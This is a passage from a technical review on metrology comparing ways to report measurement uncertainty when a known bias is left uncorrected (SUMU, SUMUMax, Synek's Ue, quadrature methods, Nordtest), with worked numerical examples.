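Pavese doubted that errors average zero after correction. He considered enlarging the uncertainty because of a doubtful correction much less serious than altering the measured value. He pointed to key comparisons, in which national laboratories measure the same quantity to check whether their results agree. These comparisons support the Mutual Recognition Arrangement, under which the laboratories accept each other's certificates. When a comparison reveals a systematic difference that nobody can explain, the arrangement requires only an uncertainty large enough to make the results compatible, and does not advise a laboratory to change its value.

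This is a good precedent for leaving unexplained differences uncorrected. If two laboratories disagree, at least one has a bias, but the comparison alone doesn't show which. The precedent is weaker for a bias whose cause and size the laboratory has established. Pavese himself called some corrections "undisputable", such as the correction for a room that is not at the reference temperature.

He also pointed out that a zero correction can mean two things. One laboratory investigates an effect and finds that its best estimate is zero, with a standard uncertainty of 1. Another finds a bias of 2, also with a standard uncertainty of 1, but does not trust the estimate enough to use it. Both report the uncorrected reading. If the second laboratory also states an uncertainty of 1, its report looks as good as the first one's, although the laboratory has evidence that its interval is in the wrong place.

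Pavese proposed treating corrections as inputs to the measurement model, as in clause 4.1.2 of the GUM, rather than as adjustments the laboratory has already made, as in clause 3.2.4. Each correction would have a probability distribution centred on the estimated bias. A computer can then draw random values of all the inputs and calculate the result thousands of times, and the average of these results includes the corrections. This makes the calculation more consistent, but the laboratory still has to decide how far to trust its estimate of the bias, and Pavese thought this question had no easy or universal answer.

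### A pressure gauge evaluated in three ways

Bošnjaković, Karahodžić and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement models involving additive or multiplicative corrections*, applied three treatments of a known bias to the same data. The paper is part of EMUE, a European collection of worked examples in uncertainty evaluation. The data come from calibrating a vacuum gauge at 17 pressures between about 11 Pa and 11 kPa. At each pressure, the laboratory compared the gauge with a reference instrument whose reading needed a correction of +0.05 %, with an expanded uncertainty of 1 Pa. The owner's specification allowed the gauge an error of 0.5 % of the reading.

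In the first scenario, the laboratory applies the correction and includes its uncertainty, which the authors call best practice. In the second, the laboratory leaves out the correction and enlarges the uncertainty, treating the 0.05 % as the half-width of a rectangular distribution around zero. The authors call this "poor (albeit common) practice" for a known bias, but more justified when the laboratory knows only a range for the bias. In the third, the laboratory omits both the correction and its uncertainty.

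For each scenario they calculated the conformance probability, the probability that the gauge meets its specification given the measured error and its uncertainty:

| Reference pressure | Corrected | Uncorrected, larger uncertainty | Correction and its uncertainty ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 161 Pa | 72.4 % | 73.4 % | 87.7 % |
| 256 Pa | 74.5 % | 77.8 % | 83.8 % |
| 403 Pa | 87.3 % | 85.9 % | 88.8 % |
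| 648 Pa | 89.2 % | 88.6 % | 89.9 % |
| 979 Pa | 87.1 % | 84.2 % | 84.8 % |
| 1,611 Pa | 99.3 % | 98.3 % | 98.6 % |
| 2,505 Pa and above | 100 % | 100 % | 100 % |

At 161 Pa, ignoring the correction makes the gauge look much better, mainly because the calculation then omits the 1 Pa uncertainty. An owner who required a probability of 80 % would accept the gauge there on the third calculation and reject it on the other two. Enlarging the uncertainty usually lowers the probability slightly, but at 256 Pa the probability rises because the uncorrected value happens to be closer to the middle of the permitted range. Bošnjaković and colleagues warn against generalizing from these figures, which depend on this particular gauge and correction.

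Conformance probability can also hide a large difference between ways of treating the bias. At the highest pressure, 10.9 kPa, the specification allows an error of about 55 Pa, so the gauge passes under any treatment. Its corrected error is −1.2 ± 1.5 Pa. Leaving the bias uncorrected and enlarging the uncertainty gives 4.3 ± 6.5 Pa, which is more than four times as wide. Ignoring the correction gives 4.3 ± 1.1 Pa, which doesn't overlap the corrected interval. If the correction were ignored, anyone who later used this gauge as a reference would carry over an error of more than 5 Pa with a stated uncertainty of about 1 Pa.

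### Current guidance

UKAS, whose employee John Greenwood co-authored the pressure example, advises correction where the data support it. If an instrument has a reliable history of drift, a laboratory can predict its present error, correct the reading and include the uncertainty of the prediction. If the data are too few or show no clear trend, the laboratory assigns a limit to the possible change. In the current edition of its guide, dated March 2024, UKAS describes the reported value as the best estimate of the measurand.

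JCGM recently amended the GUM to add a correction for nonlinear models, where inserting the best estimate of every input can give a biased result (ISO, *Uncertainty of measurement*, 2026). Bich (2025), in *Motivation for AMENDMENT 1 to JCGM 100:2008 (GUM:1995 with minor corrections)*, explains the problem with the height of a liquid column. If the measuring device leans by a small angle β in either direction, it reads too long, because the height is the reading multiplied by cos β. For a reading of 1,000 mm and a standard uncertainty of 0.02 radians in β, the average excess is 0.2 mm. The laboratory should subtract this, even though the best estimate of β is zero and inserting it would give no correction. An annex of the GUM already contained this correction, and the amendment moves it into the main text. The draft that JCGM circulated in 2025 changes only one clause and one example, and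 leaves the passages on known bias as they were.

Font Avila concludes that the same passages leave the choice to the person making the measurement. He cites an annex of ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for accrediting laboratories, which requires them to take the bias of their equipment into account but allows several ways of doing so. His own test is whether the uncertainty is small enough for the purpose. For example, a scale with a permitted error of ±2 mg can be checked without correction if the reference weight's error is at most 0.3 mg, a ratio of 6.7 to 1. A cheaper weight with an error of up to 1 mg gives a ratio of only 2 to 1, so the laboratory has to use the weight's calibrated value, which is known to 0.33 mg.

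In another of Font Avila's examples, a laboratory calibrates a dial thermometer against a standard that needs a correction of 0.021 °C. The uncertainty from reading the dial is 0.29 °C. With the correction, the expanded uncertainty is about 0.58 °C. If the laboratory skips the correction and uses the standard's maximum error of ±0.10 °C instead, the expanded uncertainty is 0.59 °C. The correction is therefore unnecessary here, but the bias is only 7 % of the reading uncertainty, and JCGM already allows laboratories to ignore one that small. Font Avila also quotes JCGM's remark about unacceptable expense, although JCGM follows that remark with the mean correction. Neither argument justifies leaving in a bias several times larger than u_c.

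For laboratories that do so anyway, the GUM has no formula that keeps the reading as it is. NIST's handbook instead lists five properties that an enlarged uncertainty should have, which it takes from Phillips and Eberhardt:

1. It is never smaller than the uncertainty of the corrected result.
2. It becomes equal to that uncertainty if the laboratory applies the correction.
3. Its coverage is at least as high as that of the corrected result.
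4. Users can carry both the uncertainty and the bias into later uncertainty statements.
5. It is easy to calculate.

Adding the largest correction to U meets the third and fifth requirements. It can also meet the fourth if the laboratory states the bias and u_c separately alongside the interval, but fails it if the laboratory publishes only the total.

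## Adding the bias linearly

Phillips and colleagues published the five requirements in 1997, together with a method designed to meet them, which they named SUMU. Their wording is stricter than NIST's summary in two ways. They also treat a large overestimate of the uncertainty as a fault, and they apply the coverage requirement to every coverage factor and every size of bias, so k = 2 must give at least 95 % coverage for normally distributed errors even if the bias is ten times u_c.

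SUMU adds the bias to the expanded uncertainty on one side of the result and subtracts it on the other.

### Deriving the interval

The derivation starts from the interval that the laboratory would report if it corrected the result. The corrected value is y − δ and its expanded uncertainty is U = k·u_c, so

(y − δ) − U ≤ Y ≤ (y − δ) + U.

Grouping δ with U gives

y − (U + δ) ≤ Y ≤ y + (U − δ).

The limits are the same as before, but they are now expressed as distances from the uncorrected value y. The upper half-width is U₊ = U − δ and the lower one is U₋ = U + δ. If the instrument reads high, δ is positive and the interval extends further below the reading than above it.

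SUMU is therefore asymmetric. "Linear addition" can also refer to a symmetric interval, y ± (U + |δ|), which is wider. *Uncertainty for uncorrected measurement results in X-ray computed tomography* lists the two as separate methods.

For the measuring machine that reads 4.0 µm low, u_c is 5.3 µm and k = 2, which gives

U₊ = 10.6 − (−4.0) = 14.6 µm,

U₋ = 10.6 + (−4.0) = 6.6 µm.

If the machine shows exactly 100 mm, the length of the part is between 99.9934 and 100.0146 mm. Correcting the reading first would give 100.0040 ± 0.0106 mm, which is the same interval. SUMU therefore has the same coverage as the corrected result here, even if the errors do not follow a normal distribution.

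### Why a half-width cannot be negative

A bias larger than U makes one half-width negative. With u_c = 1, k = 2 and δ = 3, the formulas give U₊ = −1 and U₋ = 5, so the interval runs from y − 5 to y − 1 and does not contain the reported value. This is correct, because the instrument reads so high that the true value is almost certainly lower than the reading. But a negative upper uncertainty on a data sheet would confuse most people.

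Phillips and colleagues were particularly concerned about factories that use the half-widths to set acceptance limits. Suppose a part may deviate from its nominal size by up to 10 units, and the factory accepts it only if the whole uncertainty interval lies within this tolerance. With U₊ = −1, the factory would accept readings up to 11, one unit over the limit. This would be correct, since a reading of 11 corresponds to a corrected value of 8, but an inspector could easily think it was a mistake.

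They therefore replace a negative half-width with zero. In the example, the interval becomes y − 5 to y, and the factory rejects the parts that read between 10 and 11. The interval is 5 units wide instead of 4, and its coverage rises from 95.4 % to 97.6 %.

Phillips and colleagues describe the drawback as a somewhat wider interval, which is fair for a bias slightly larger than U. For larger biases the interval keeps growing, because it must extend from the reading to the far side of the corrected interval. At δ = 10 it is 12 units wide, three times the width of the corrected interval, and its coverage is still only 97.7 %. This width is hard to reconcile with their objection to large overestimates. For the position indicators, which read 0.5 % high with a spread of 0.1 %, SUMU gives limits of +0 and −0.7 %, a width of 0.7 % compared with 0.4 % for corrected readings.

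### What the laboratory has to report

When both half-widths are positive, a user can recover the bias and the standard uncertainty from them. The bias is half the difference, (U₋ − U₊)/2, and the standard uncertainty u_c is the sum divided by 2k. For the measuring machine, the bias is (6.6 − 14.6)/2 = −4.0 µm and u_c is (14.6 + 6.6)/4 = 5.3 µm.

This calculation fails if the laboratory has replaced a negative half-width with zero. For the position indicators, it gives a bias of 0.35 % and a standard uncertainty of 0.175 %, instead of 0.5 % and 0.1 %. Phillips and colleagues avoid the problem by including the combined standard uncertainty, the bias with its sign, and the expanded uncertainty in a complete statement. A later user can then ignore the expanded uncertainty and work from the other two.

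The laboratory also has to recalculate the half-widths if a customer wants a different coverage factor, because k·u_c changes with the factor but the bias does not. The measuring machine has half-widths of +9.3 and −1.3 µm at k = 1. Someone used to symmetric intervals might double these to get k = 2, but that also doubles the bias. This gives +18.6 and −2.6 µm instead of +14.6 and −6.6 µm, so the interval sits too far up and the coverage falls to 89 %.

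### Several biases in one result

When several known biases affect the same reading, Phillips and colleagues add them, keeping their signs. Their second example is the factory that measures 100 mm parts at about 25 °C, where thermal expansion makes the readings 6.5 µm too long. The temperature varies between 20 and 30 °C. If every value in that range is equally probable, the standard uncertainty is 2.9 °C, or 3.8 µm in length. All other sources together contribute 7.0 µm, so the combined standard uncertainty u_c is 8.0 µm and the half-widths are +9.4 and −22.4 µm.

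If the machine that reads 4.0 µm low also has this thermal bias, the net bias is −4.0 + 6.5 = +2.5 µm. The standard uncertainties still combine in quadrature:

u_c = √(5.3² + 8.0²) = 9.6 µm.

The half-widths are then +16.7 and −21.7 µm. Adding the absolute values of the two biases would give a total of 10.5 µm and a symmetric interval of ±29.7 µm.

The biases cancel only while both are present. If the factory cooled to 20 °C, the thermal bias would disappear and the machine would again read 4.0 µm low, but the uncertainty statement would still imply that it read 2.5 µm high. A laboratory that adds biases with their signs therefore has to know that they occur together.

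Two estimates can also include part of the same effect. In the last example, the factory fits an accessory to the machine and finds from ten measurements of a second reference standard that it adds a bias of −2.0 µm. The engineers believe that the −4.0 µm already includes between 30 % and 50 % of this. They subtract the middle of the range, 40 % or −0.8 µm, so that they do not count it twice:

δ = −4.0 + 6.5 − 2.0 + 0.8 = +1.3 µm.

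The overlap is uncertain by up to ±10 % of the accessory's bias, or ±0.2 µm. Dividing by √3 gives a standard uncertainty of 0.12 µm, which goes into u_c with the uncertainties from the ten measurements and the second standard. The combined uncertainty u_c is then 9.7 µm, and the half-widths are +18.1 and −20.7 µm. The roughness of the overlap estimate matters little here, because ignoring the overlap completely would shift the interval by only 0.8 µm.

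### Why not correct the result?

To calculate SUMU, the laboratory needs δ, its sign and u_c, which are also enough to correct the result. The corrected result with an ordinary ±U covers the same interval as SUMU, unless one of the SUMU half-widths is zero. It may therefore seem pointless to report unequal half-widths around a value the laboratory knows to be wrong.

Phillips and colleagues answer with the case of an automated instrument that is sensitive to temperature, pressure or humidity but has no sensor for it. The user cannot insert a correction because they are locked out of the software that records the readings, but they may still be able to set the limits between which the instrument accepts a part. They then need to calculate the uncertainty only once, instead of correcting the reading for every part by hand.

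Suppose the measuring machine inspects 100 mm parts with a tolerance of ±50 µm. With SUMU, a reading must be at least 6.6 µm above the lower limit and 14.6 µm below the upper one, so the user sets the machine to accept deviations between −43.4 and +35.4 µm. If the user could correct the readings, the margin would be 10.6 µm at both ends, and the machine would accept corrected deviations between −39.4 and +39.4 µm. Because the machine reads 4.0 µm low, both methods accept the same parts, although with SUMU the recorded values remain uncorrected.

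*Calculation of Measurement Uncertainty Using Prior Information* uses the same approach for a correction whose direction changes from part to part. If a factory knows how its parts usually vary, it can improve a measurement by moving it towards the average, which lowers high readings and raises low ones. The factory can treat this adjustment as a bias and make the half-widths unequal, again with a minimum of zero, instead of correcting every reading.

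The reply is convincing when results are used to accept or reject parts. It is weaker for a calibration certificate, where each result has to be written down anyway and the corrected one is just as easy to write. It also does not help a laboratory that left the bias uncorrected because it doubted the estimate. SUMU puts the interval in the same place as a correction would, so it relies on the estimate just as much.

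### Symmetric intervals and SUMUMax

Phillips and colleagues considered making the interval symmetric by using the larger half-width on both sides. They rejected this because it narrows the range of acceptable readings with no economic benefit. In the example with a tolerance of ±50 µm, only readings between −35.4 and +35.4 µm would pass. Parts reading between −43.4 and −35.4 µm would fail, although they are acceptable under SUMU.

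The symmetric interval they rejected is SUMUMax, y ± (k·u_c + |δ|). It has practical advantages. Customers often expect a single figure after the ± sign, and report forms are often designed for one. A laboratory that uses |δ| also cannot get the direction wrong by confusing the bias with the correction.

SUMUMax also protects against a bias estimate that does not apply to the sample. For the measuring machine, it gives ±14.6 µm. If the bias for a particular kind of part were zero instead of −4.0 µm, SUMU would cover the true length 89 % of the time and SUMUMax 99.4 %. If the bias were +4.0 µm, coverage would be 69 % for SUMU and 97.7 % for SUMUMax. A laboratory that knows roughly how large its bias can be but is unsure of its sign therefore has good reason to accept the wider interval.

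In *Treatment of bias in estimating measurement uncertainty*, O'Donnell and Hibbert (2005) compared SUMUMax with ways of correcting for bias and other ways of enlarging the uncertainty. They simulated chemical measurements with a range of biases in 125,000 iterations, using Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads the random values evenly over the possible range, and counted how often each interval contained the true value. Estimating the bias and always correcting it was consistently best. Among the methods that enlarge the uncertainty, they preferred SUMUMax when the bias was significant.

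Their formula uses the "run bias", the bias of one series of analyses. Kadis (2008), in *Evaluation of measurement uncertainty in analytical chemistry*, considers it a mistake to account for run bias while ignoring a persistent bias. If a chemist recalibrates an instrument every morning, the calibration error stays constant during the day but changes the next day. A value of u_c based on results from many days already includes this variation, so adding the day's bias would count it twice. If a customer's samples were all analysed on one day, every result still has the same error, but the laboratory needs a separate estimate of u_c for that day before it can add the bias.

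When the bias is large, the extra width of SUMUMax uses up much of the tolerance zone. Phillips and colleagues consider a zone four times as wide as the corrected interval. If the bias is four times u_c and k = 2, a corrected result takes up 25 % of the zone, SUMU takes up 37.5 %, and SUMUMax takes up 75 %.

### Reducing the multiplier: Synek's Ue

SUMUMax is wider than necessary, even for a symmetric interval. An ordinary 95 % interval misses the measurand 2.5 % of the time on each side. With a large bias, one limit of SUMUMax is so far away that the measurand practically never falls beyond it, so the interval misses only on the other side, 2.5 % of the time. In 2005 Synek proposed a narrower interval, Ue, which allows misses on that side 5 % of the time.

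Ue keeps the full size of the bias but replaces k with a smaller multiplier m:

U = |δ| + m·u_c.

To find m, suppose that the bias is positive and that u_c is the standard deviation of the random error ε. The total error is δ + ε, and the interval contains the measurand if

−(δ + m·u_c) ≤ δ + ε ≤ δ + m·u_c.

Subtracting δ from all three parts gives

−2δ − m·u_c ≤ ε ≤ m·u_c.

Dividing by u_c turns ε into a standard normal variable and δ into the bias ratio r. The probability of the measurand being in the interval is therefore Φ(m) − Φ(−m − 2r), and m has to satisfy

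Φ(m) − Φ(−m − 2r) = 0.95.

A negative bias leads to the same equation. At r = 0 it is the usual condition for a two-sided interval, and m = 1.96. As r grows, the second term disappears and the condition becomes Φ(m) = 0.95, which gives m = 1.645. There is no simple formula for the values in between, but a spreadsheet can find them by trial and error. For u_c = 1 and k = 2, the full widths of the intervals are:

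| Bias ratio r | m | Ue | SUMUMax | SUMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.96 | 3.92 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 0.25 | 1.77 | 4.04 | 4.50 | 4.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.68 | 4.36 | 5.00 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 5.29 | 6.00 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 1.645 | 7.29 | 8.00 | 4.00 |
| 4 | 1.645 | 11.29 | 12.00 | 6.00 |

Most of the change in m happens before the bias reaches half of u_c. From r = 1 onwards, a laboratory can use 1.65 for m. For the measuring machine, m is also 1.65, so Ue is 4.0 + 1.65 × 5.3, or ±12.7 µm, compared with ±14.6 µm for SUMUMax.

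Ue is never more than 0.71u_c narrower than SUMUMax, so the difference matters less as the bias grows. Ue is 12 % narrower at r = 1 but only 6 % narrower at r = 4, where it is still almost twice as wide as SUMU.

The narrower interval, Ue, also depends more on the assumption that errors are normally distributed. SUMUMax always contains the whole corrected interval, so its coverage cannot be lower than that of the corrected result, whereas Ue leaves out part of the corrected interval on one side. Suppose the instrument reads high and its random errors have an exponential distribution, with many small negative errors and a few large positive ones. If the bias is at least u_c, SUMUMax covers the measurand 95 % of the time and Ue covers it 93 % of the time.

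### Large and small numbers of readings

In 2008, Magnusson and Ellison reviewed the published methods for chemical laboratories, comparing their coverage and ease of use. They considered that testing laboratories want a simple, consistent method and a symmetric interval, which rules out SUMU. For most cases with large degrees of freedom, they preferred Ue because it has the required coverage for any size of bias without the excess width of SUMUMax.

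The degrees of freedom indicate how much data a standard deviation is based on. A set of n readings has n − 1. The equation for m assumes that the laboratory knows u_c well, but a standard deviation calculated from five readings is itself uncertain by about 36 %. When it is too small, the interval is too narrow. The usual remedy is to replace the normal distribution with Student's t distribution, whose multiplier is larger and depends on the degrees of freedom.

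For an unbiased result with four degrees of freedom, the multiplier rises from 1.96 to 2.78. For a large bias, where only one side matters, it rises from 1.645 to 2.13. If a laboratory kept 1.645, its intervals would cover the measurand 91 % of the time instead of 95 %.

Between these two cases, Ue loses much of its simplicity. A single column of values for m is not enough, because m depends on both the bias ratio and the degrees of freedom. The laboratory also has to calculate the bias ratio from the same uncertain u_c. If u_c combines components with different degrees of freedom, the laboratory also needs an effective number of degrees of freedom for u_c.

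Magnusson and Ellison therefore accepted combining a modest bias with the other components in quadrature when there are few degrees of freedom. This gives a similar interval and is easier to adapt to a small number of readings, but they noted that the coverage is accurate only over a narrower range of biases.

### Coordinate measuring machines

A coordinate measuring machine (CMM) determines the dimensions of a part from the positions of points on its surface. The standard ISO 15530-3 describes how to evaluate the measurement uncertainty by measuring a calibrated part similar to the ones under inspection. The first edition, ISO's *Geometrical Product Specifications (GPS)* (2004), requires at least 20 such measurements in at least 10 cycles. Their average difference from the calibrated value is an estimate of the bias.

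The calibrated part has to resemble the actual parts closely. Dimensions above 250 mm may differ by up to 10 %, smaller ones by up to 25 mm, and angles by up to 5°. The user also has to measure all the parts with the same strategy and probe. Both SUMU and a correction require the bias found on the calibrated part to apply to the other parts too, and these conditions make that more plausible.

In this standard, b means the systematic error, whereas in the GUM it means the correction. The 2004 edition has a symbol for this error but none for its standard uncertainty. This would fit a formula that adds |b| outside the square root, as SUMUMax does, although a list of symbols alone doesn't establish how the terms combine.

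The second version, ISO's *Geometrical product specifications (GPS)* (2011), adds the symbol u_b for the standard uncertainty of the systematic error. It refers to four uncertainty contributions and requires users to report results as y ± U with k = 2, which excludes an asymmetric interval. ISO confirmed this edition in October 2022, and it is still current.

Jiménez, Torralba and colleagues (2017), in *Experimental Approach for the Uncertainty Assessment of 3D Complex Geometry Dimensional Measurements*, use four terms of this kind for measurements by X-ray computed tomography. They take their formula from VDI/VDE 2630-2.1, a German guideline for such measurements:

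U = k·√(u_cal² + u_p² + u_w² + u_b²).

The first three terms are the standard uncertainties from calibrating the reference part, from the measurement procedure and from variations in material and manufacturing. The fourth, u_b, is the standard uncertainty associated with the systematic error. If u_b covers only the uncertainty of the bias estimate, the formula gives the right interval for a corrected result. The formula doesn't include the bias itself, so the interval is too narrow if the user leaves the reading uncorrected.

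Kraemer and Lanza (2016) use a similar formula for computed tomography but put b itself under the square root, treating the bias as a random error. For the machine that reads 4.0 µm low, the uncertainty is ±10.6 µm if the root includes the uncertainty of the bias but not the bias itself, ±13.3 µm if it includes both, and ±14.6 µm if the bias is added outside the root.

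## Combining the bias in quadrature

Before Kraemer and Lanza put a known bias under the square root, Phillips and colleagues had seen factories that were trying to follow the GUM do the same in the 1990s. There is also a mathematical argument for this method that doesn't require treating the bias as random.

### The mean squared deviation

Suppose a laboratory reports y although it knows that the best estimate of the measurand is y − δ. The measurand's deviation from the reported value has two parts:

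Y − y = [Y − (y − δ)] − δ.

The part in brackets is the deviation from the best estimate. It averages zero and its standard deviation is u_c. The other part, δ, is constant. Squaring the sum gives a product of the two parts as well as their squares, but the product averages zero because the bracket does. The mean squared deviation is therefore

E(Y − y)² = u_c² + δ².

Krystek (2010), in *Bayesian theory of systematic measurement deviations*, combines this result with Gauss's definition of the best estimate as the value around which the mean squared deviation is smallest. That value is y − δ, where the mean squared deviation is u_c², the square of the ordinary standard uncertainty. For any other value that a laboratory might report, Krystek also uses the square root of the mean squared deviation around that value as the uncertainty. For an uncorrected result, this gives √(u_c² + δ²). It is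 never smaller than u_c, which Krystek considers reasonable because ignoring information should increase the uncertainty.

Krystek only outlines the derivation and refers to a two-page 1998 note by Lira and Wöger for the details. Their longer paper from the same year, *The evaluation of the uncertainty in knowing a directly measured quantity* (Lira and Wöger, 1998), considers a user who has the uncertainty of a correction but needs the uncertainty of the uncorrected result. Under some conditions, the user can calculate one from the other if they also know the number of calibration measurements and the uncertainty of the reference standard.

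Colclough's objection to quadrature does not apply to this derivation, because the random error varies around zero. The result is also what someone needs if the loss from an error grows with the square of the error.

However, this applies only to a single result. Klauenberg, Wübbeler and Elster (2019), in *About not Correcting for Systematic Effects*, derive the formula from the same expected squared error, but conclude that √(u_c² + δ²) is not a standard uncertainty and cannot be used as one in further calculations. The usual rule for an average assumes independent errors, but the readings share the bias. For 25 readings with u_c = 1 and δ = 2, the rule gives an uncertainty of √5/√25, or 0.45, although the average is still 2 too high. Klauenberg and colleagues therefore advise against reporting an uncorrected value with this uncertainty in a calibration certificate, because customers use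 certificates in their own calculations.

### Squaring before or after expanding

Multiplying Krystek's uncertainty by the coverage factor gives the interval that Phillips and colleagues call RSSuc:

y ± k·√(u_c² + δ²).

In RSSU, the laboratory first expands u_c and then combines it with the bias:

y ± √(k²·u_c² + δ²).

The two are identical for k = 1. For larger k they differ because RSSuc also multiplies the bias by k. With k moved inside the root, it is √(k²·u_c² + k²·δ²). A standard deviation needs a multiplier because random errors often exceed it. A known bias has a fixed size, so multiplying it by k allows for an error that cannot occur. Phillips and colleagues object to RSSuc for this reason. The argument from the mean squared deviation justifies the root but not the multiplication by k.

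For u_c = 1 and k = 2, the half-widths are:

| Bias ratio r | RSSU | RSSuc | SUMUMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 2.06 | 2.24 | 2.50 |
| 1 | 2.24 | 2.83 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 2.83 | 4.47 | 4.00 |
| 4 | 4.47 | 8.25 | 6.00 |

RSSuc is wider than SUMUMax once the bias exceeds 1.33u_c for k = 2, or 0.75u_c for k = 3, even though people often expect quadrature to give smaller totals than linear addition.

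RSSU, by contrast, makes the interval too narrow. At r = 4 its half-width exceeds the bias by only 0.47, which leaves very little room for a random error in the same direction, whereas a corrected result would allow 2. According to Phillips and colleagues, at r = 2 RSSU covers the measurand less than 80 % of the time, while RSSuc nearly always covers it.

The position indicators that read 0.5 % high with a spread of 0.1 % show how much the order matters. RSSuc gives ±1.02 %, so the manufacturer could not claim to meet the customer's 1 % specification, although practically every indicator meets it. RSSU gives ±0.54 %, which is within the specification, but about one indicator in three has a larger error than that.

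In the example from Phillips and colleagues where SUMU takes up 37.5 % of the tolerance zone, RSSU takes up 56 %. RSSuc takes up more than 100 %, so the factory would have to reject every part, whatever the reading.

### Dividing the bias before combining it

Analytical chemists can arrive at RSSU by another route. Barwick and Ellison's protocols for recovery, for instance, divide an uncorrected shortfall by k before combining it with the other standard uncertainties. When the laboratory later multiplies the total by k, the division cancels for the bias:

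k·√(u_c² + (δ/k)²) = √(k²·u_c² + δ²).

Suppose a method recovers 90 % of a substance, the combined standard uncertainty from other sources is 4 %, and k = 2. Dividing the 10 % bias by k gives 5 %, so the combined standard uncertainty is √(4² + 5²) = 6.4 % and the expanded uncertainty is 12.8 %. RSSU gives the same result, √(8² + 10²) = 12.8 %. If the laboratory did not divide the bias by k, the expanded uncertainty would be 2√(4² + 10²) = 21.5 %.

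The laboratory has measured a recovery of 90 % and has no reason to expect 110 %. Dividing the shortfall by k nevertheless treats it as an expanded uncertainty, as if the error could lie anywhere within about ±10 % and were as likely to be positive as negative.

The 10 % bias is a percentage of the true content, so applying it to the reported result gives too small an allowance. If the sample contains 10 mg/kg, the method reports 9 mg/kg, and the missing 1 mg/kg is 11 % of the reported value. A laboratory that takes 10 % of its own result allows for only 0.9 mg/kg. At a recovery of 50 %, the same calculation would allow for only half of the missing amount.

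The bias can also be divided by √3, the divisor for a rectangular distribution. With k = 2, this contributes 1.15|δ| to the root sum of squares, compared with |δ| in RSSU and 2|δ| in RSSuc. Font Avila applies this divisor to an instrument's maximum permissible error, not to its measured bias. He requires regular calibration to show that the errors are within the limit, and checks between calibrations to confirm that they stay there. The passage of the GUM he relies on assigns equal probability to all errors within the limits "if nothing is known" about the instrument's error curve, which is not the case when a calibration certificate states the bias.

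The University of Tartu's online course *Estimation of measurement uncertainty in chemical analysis* assigns ±0.03 ml to a 10 ml pipette whose bias nobody has investigated, which gives a standard uncertainty of 0.017 ml. The pipette could deliver too much or too little, so a distribution centred on zero is reasonable. Calibration then gives a volume of 10.006 ml with a standard uncertainty of 0.0018 ml. The laboratory now knows the direction of the error, and can reduce the uncertainty to about a tenth of its original value by correcting for it.

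### The Nordtest formula

Many environmental laboratories combine bias in quadrature because their handbook prescribes it. In the fourth edition of this Nordic handbook, Nordtest TR 537 (*Handbok för beräkning av mätosäkerhet vid miljölaboratorier*), Magnusson, Näykki and colleagues (2017) aim for a practical method that relies mainly on quality-control and validation data that laboratories already have. AQS BW's *Estimation according to NORDTEST* notes that the method is also part of the standard ISO 11352. Laboratories outside the Nordic countries use it too. *Estimation of uncertainty of measurement using AIS LIMS data* (2021), the procedure of Tayside Scientific Services, a public laboratory in Dundee, cites both the handbook and the standard and accepts data from up to four certified reference materials.

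The Nordtest method has two components. The first is the long-term variation within the laboratory, u(Rw), which includes many effects that are systematic over a short time. The University of Tartu gives the example of a laboratory that prepares a new titrant solution every week. An error in the titrant's concentration affects every result that week, but the error varies between the many batches used over a year. Quadrature is appropriate here because the variation is real and the laboratory can observe it.

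The second component, u(bias), covers what is left. The laboratory analyses several reference samples, subtracts the reference value from its own mean for each one, and calculates the root mean square of the differences:

RMS_bias = √[(b₁² + b₂² + … + b_n²)/n].

Here b is a bias, as in most of the chemical literature, and not the GUM's correction. The laboratory then adds the average standard uncertainty of the reference values, u(C_ref):

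u(bias) = √(RMS_bias² + u(C_ref)²).

Finally, it combines u(bias) with u(Rw) in quadrature and multiplies the result by 2. Since the bias is under the square root before the multiplication, the method is a version of RSSuc.

Koch (2010), in *Measurement Uncertainty*, works through an example with a single reference material, for which the formula has an extra term for the scatter of the measurements. The laboratory measures a mean of 11.9 for a certified value of 11.5, a bias of 3.48 %. Twelve measurements have a standard deviation of 2.2 %, and the certified value has a standard uncertainty of 2.21 %. So

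u(bias) = √(3.48² + 2.2²/12 + 2.21²) = 4.2 %.

The bias accounts for 70 % of the sum under the root. Without it, u(bias) would be 2.3 %, which is the uncertainty of the bias estimate and the only bias contribution to include if the result were corrected. Koch then adds two materials with biases of −0.9 % and +2.4 %, and the root mean square bias falls to 2.5 %.

### Two laboratories with the same figure

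The root mean square of the biases does not depend on their signs. Suppose two laboratories each analyse four reference materials, and both have a u(C_ref) of 1.5 % and a u(Rw) of 2 %.

| | Laboratory A | Laboratory B |
|---|---|---|
| Biases | +5, −3, −1, −1 % | +3, +3, +3, +3 % |
| Mean bias | 0 % | +3 % |
| RMS_bias | 3 % | 3 % |
| u(bias) | 3.4 % | 3.4 % |
| Expanded uncertainty, k = 2 | 7.8 % | 7.8 % |

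The square of RMS_bias equals the squared mean bias plus the variance of the individual biases around that mean. For laboratory A it comes entirely from the variance, and for laboratory B entirely from the squared mean bias.

Laboratory A can reasonably describe its bias with a distribution centred on zero. The University of Tartu notes that bias can change in size and even in sign between samples that look alike, such as different varieties of apple. If A's customers send samples as varied as its four materials, the laboratory cannot predict the direction of the next error, and subtracting the mean bias would change nothing. However, the 3 % is based on only four materials and is uncertain by about a third.

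For laboratory B, the same description contradicts the data. A result of 100 should be about 97, and half of the assumed distribution covers negative biases, which the laboratory has never observed. If the errors in the four reference values are independent, the uncertainty of the mean bias is 1.5/√4, or 0.75 %, and a corrected result has an expanded uncertainty of only 4.3 %. The corrected interval runs from 93 to 101 and the Nordtest interval from 92 to 108, so almost all the extra width is above 101, where the true value is least likely to be.

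The consequences are more serious if an agency averages results from 25 lakes, with one sample from each. If A's biases vary independently from lake to lake, their contribution falls from 3 % to 0.6 %, but B's average is still 3 % too high. Both laboratories report the same expanded uncertainty, so the agency cannot tell which average to trust.

A can also end up in B's position if a customer sends only samples that resemble the first reference material, because A's bias for that customer is then +5 % every time. The University of Tartu therefore advises laboratories to estimate the bias component separately for each type of sample and each concentration level. But the more finely a laboratory divides its data, the fewer materials remain in each group. With a single material per group, the formula again contains one known bias with one sign, as in Koch's first example. If that bias is large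 compared with its uncertainty, the laboratory has a good reason to correct it.

### The dispute in medical laboratories

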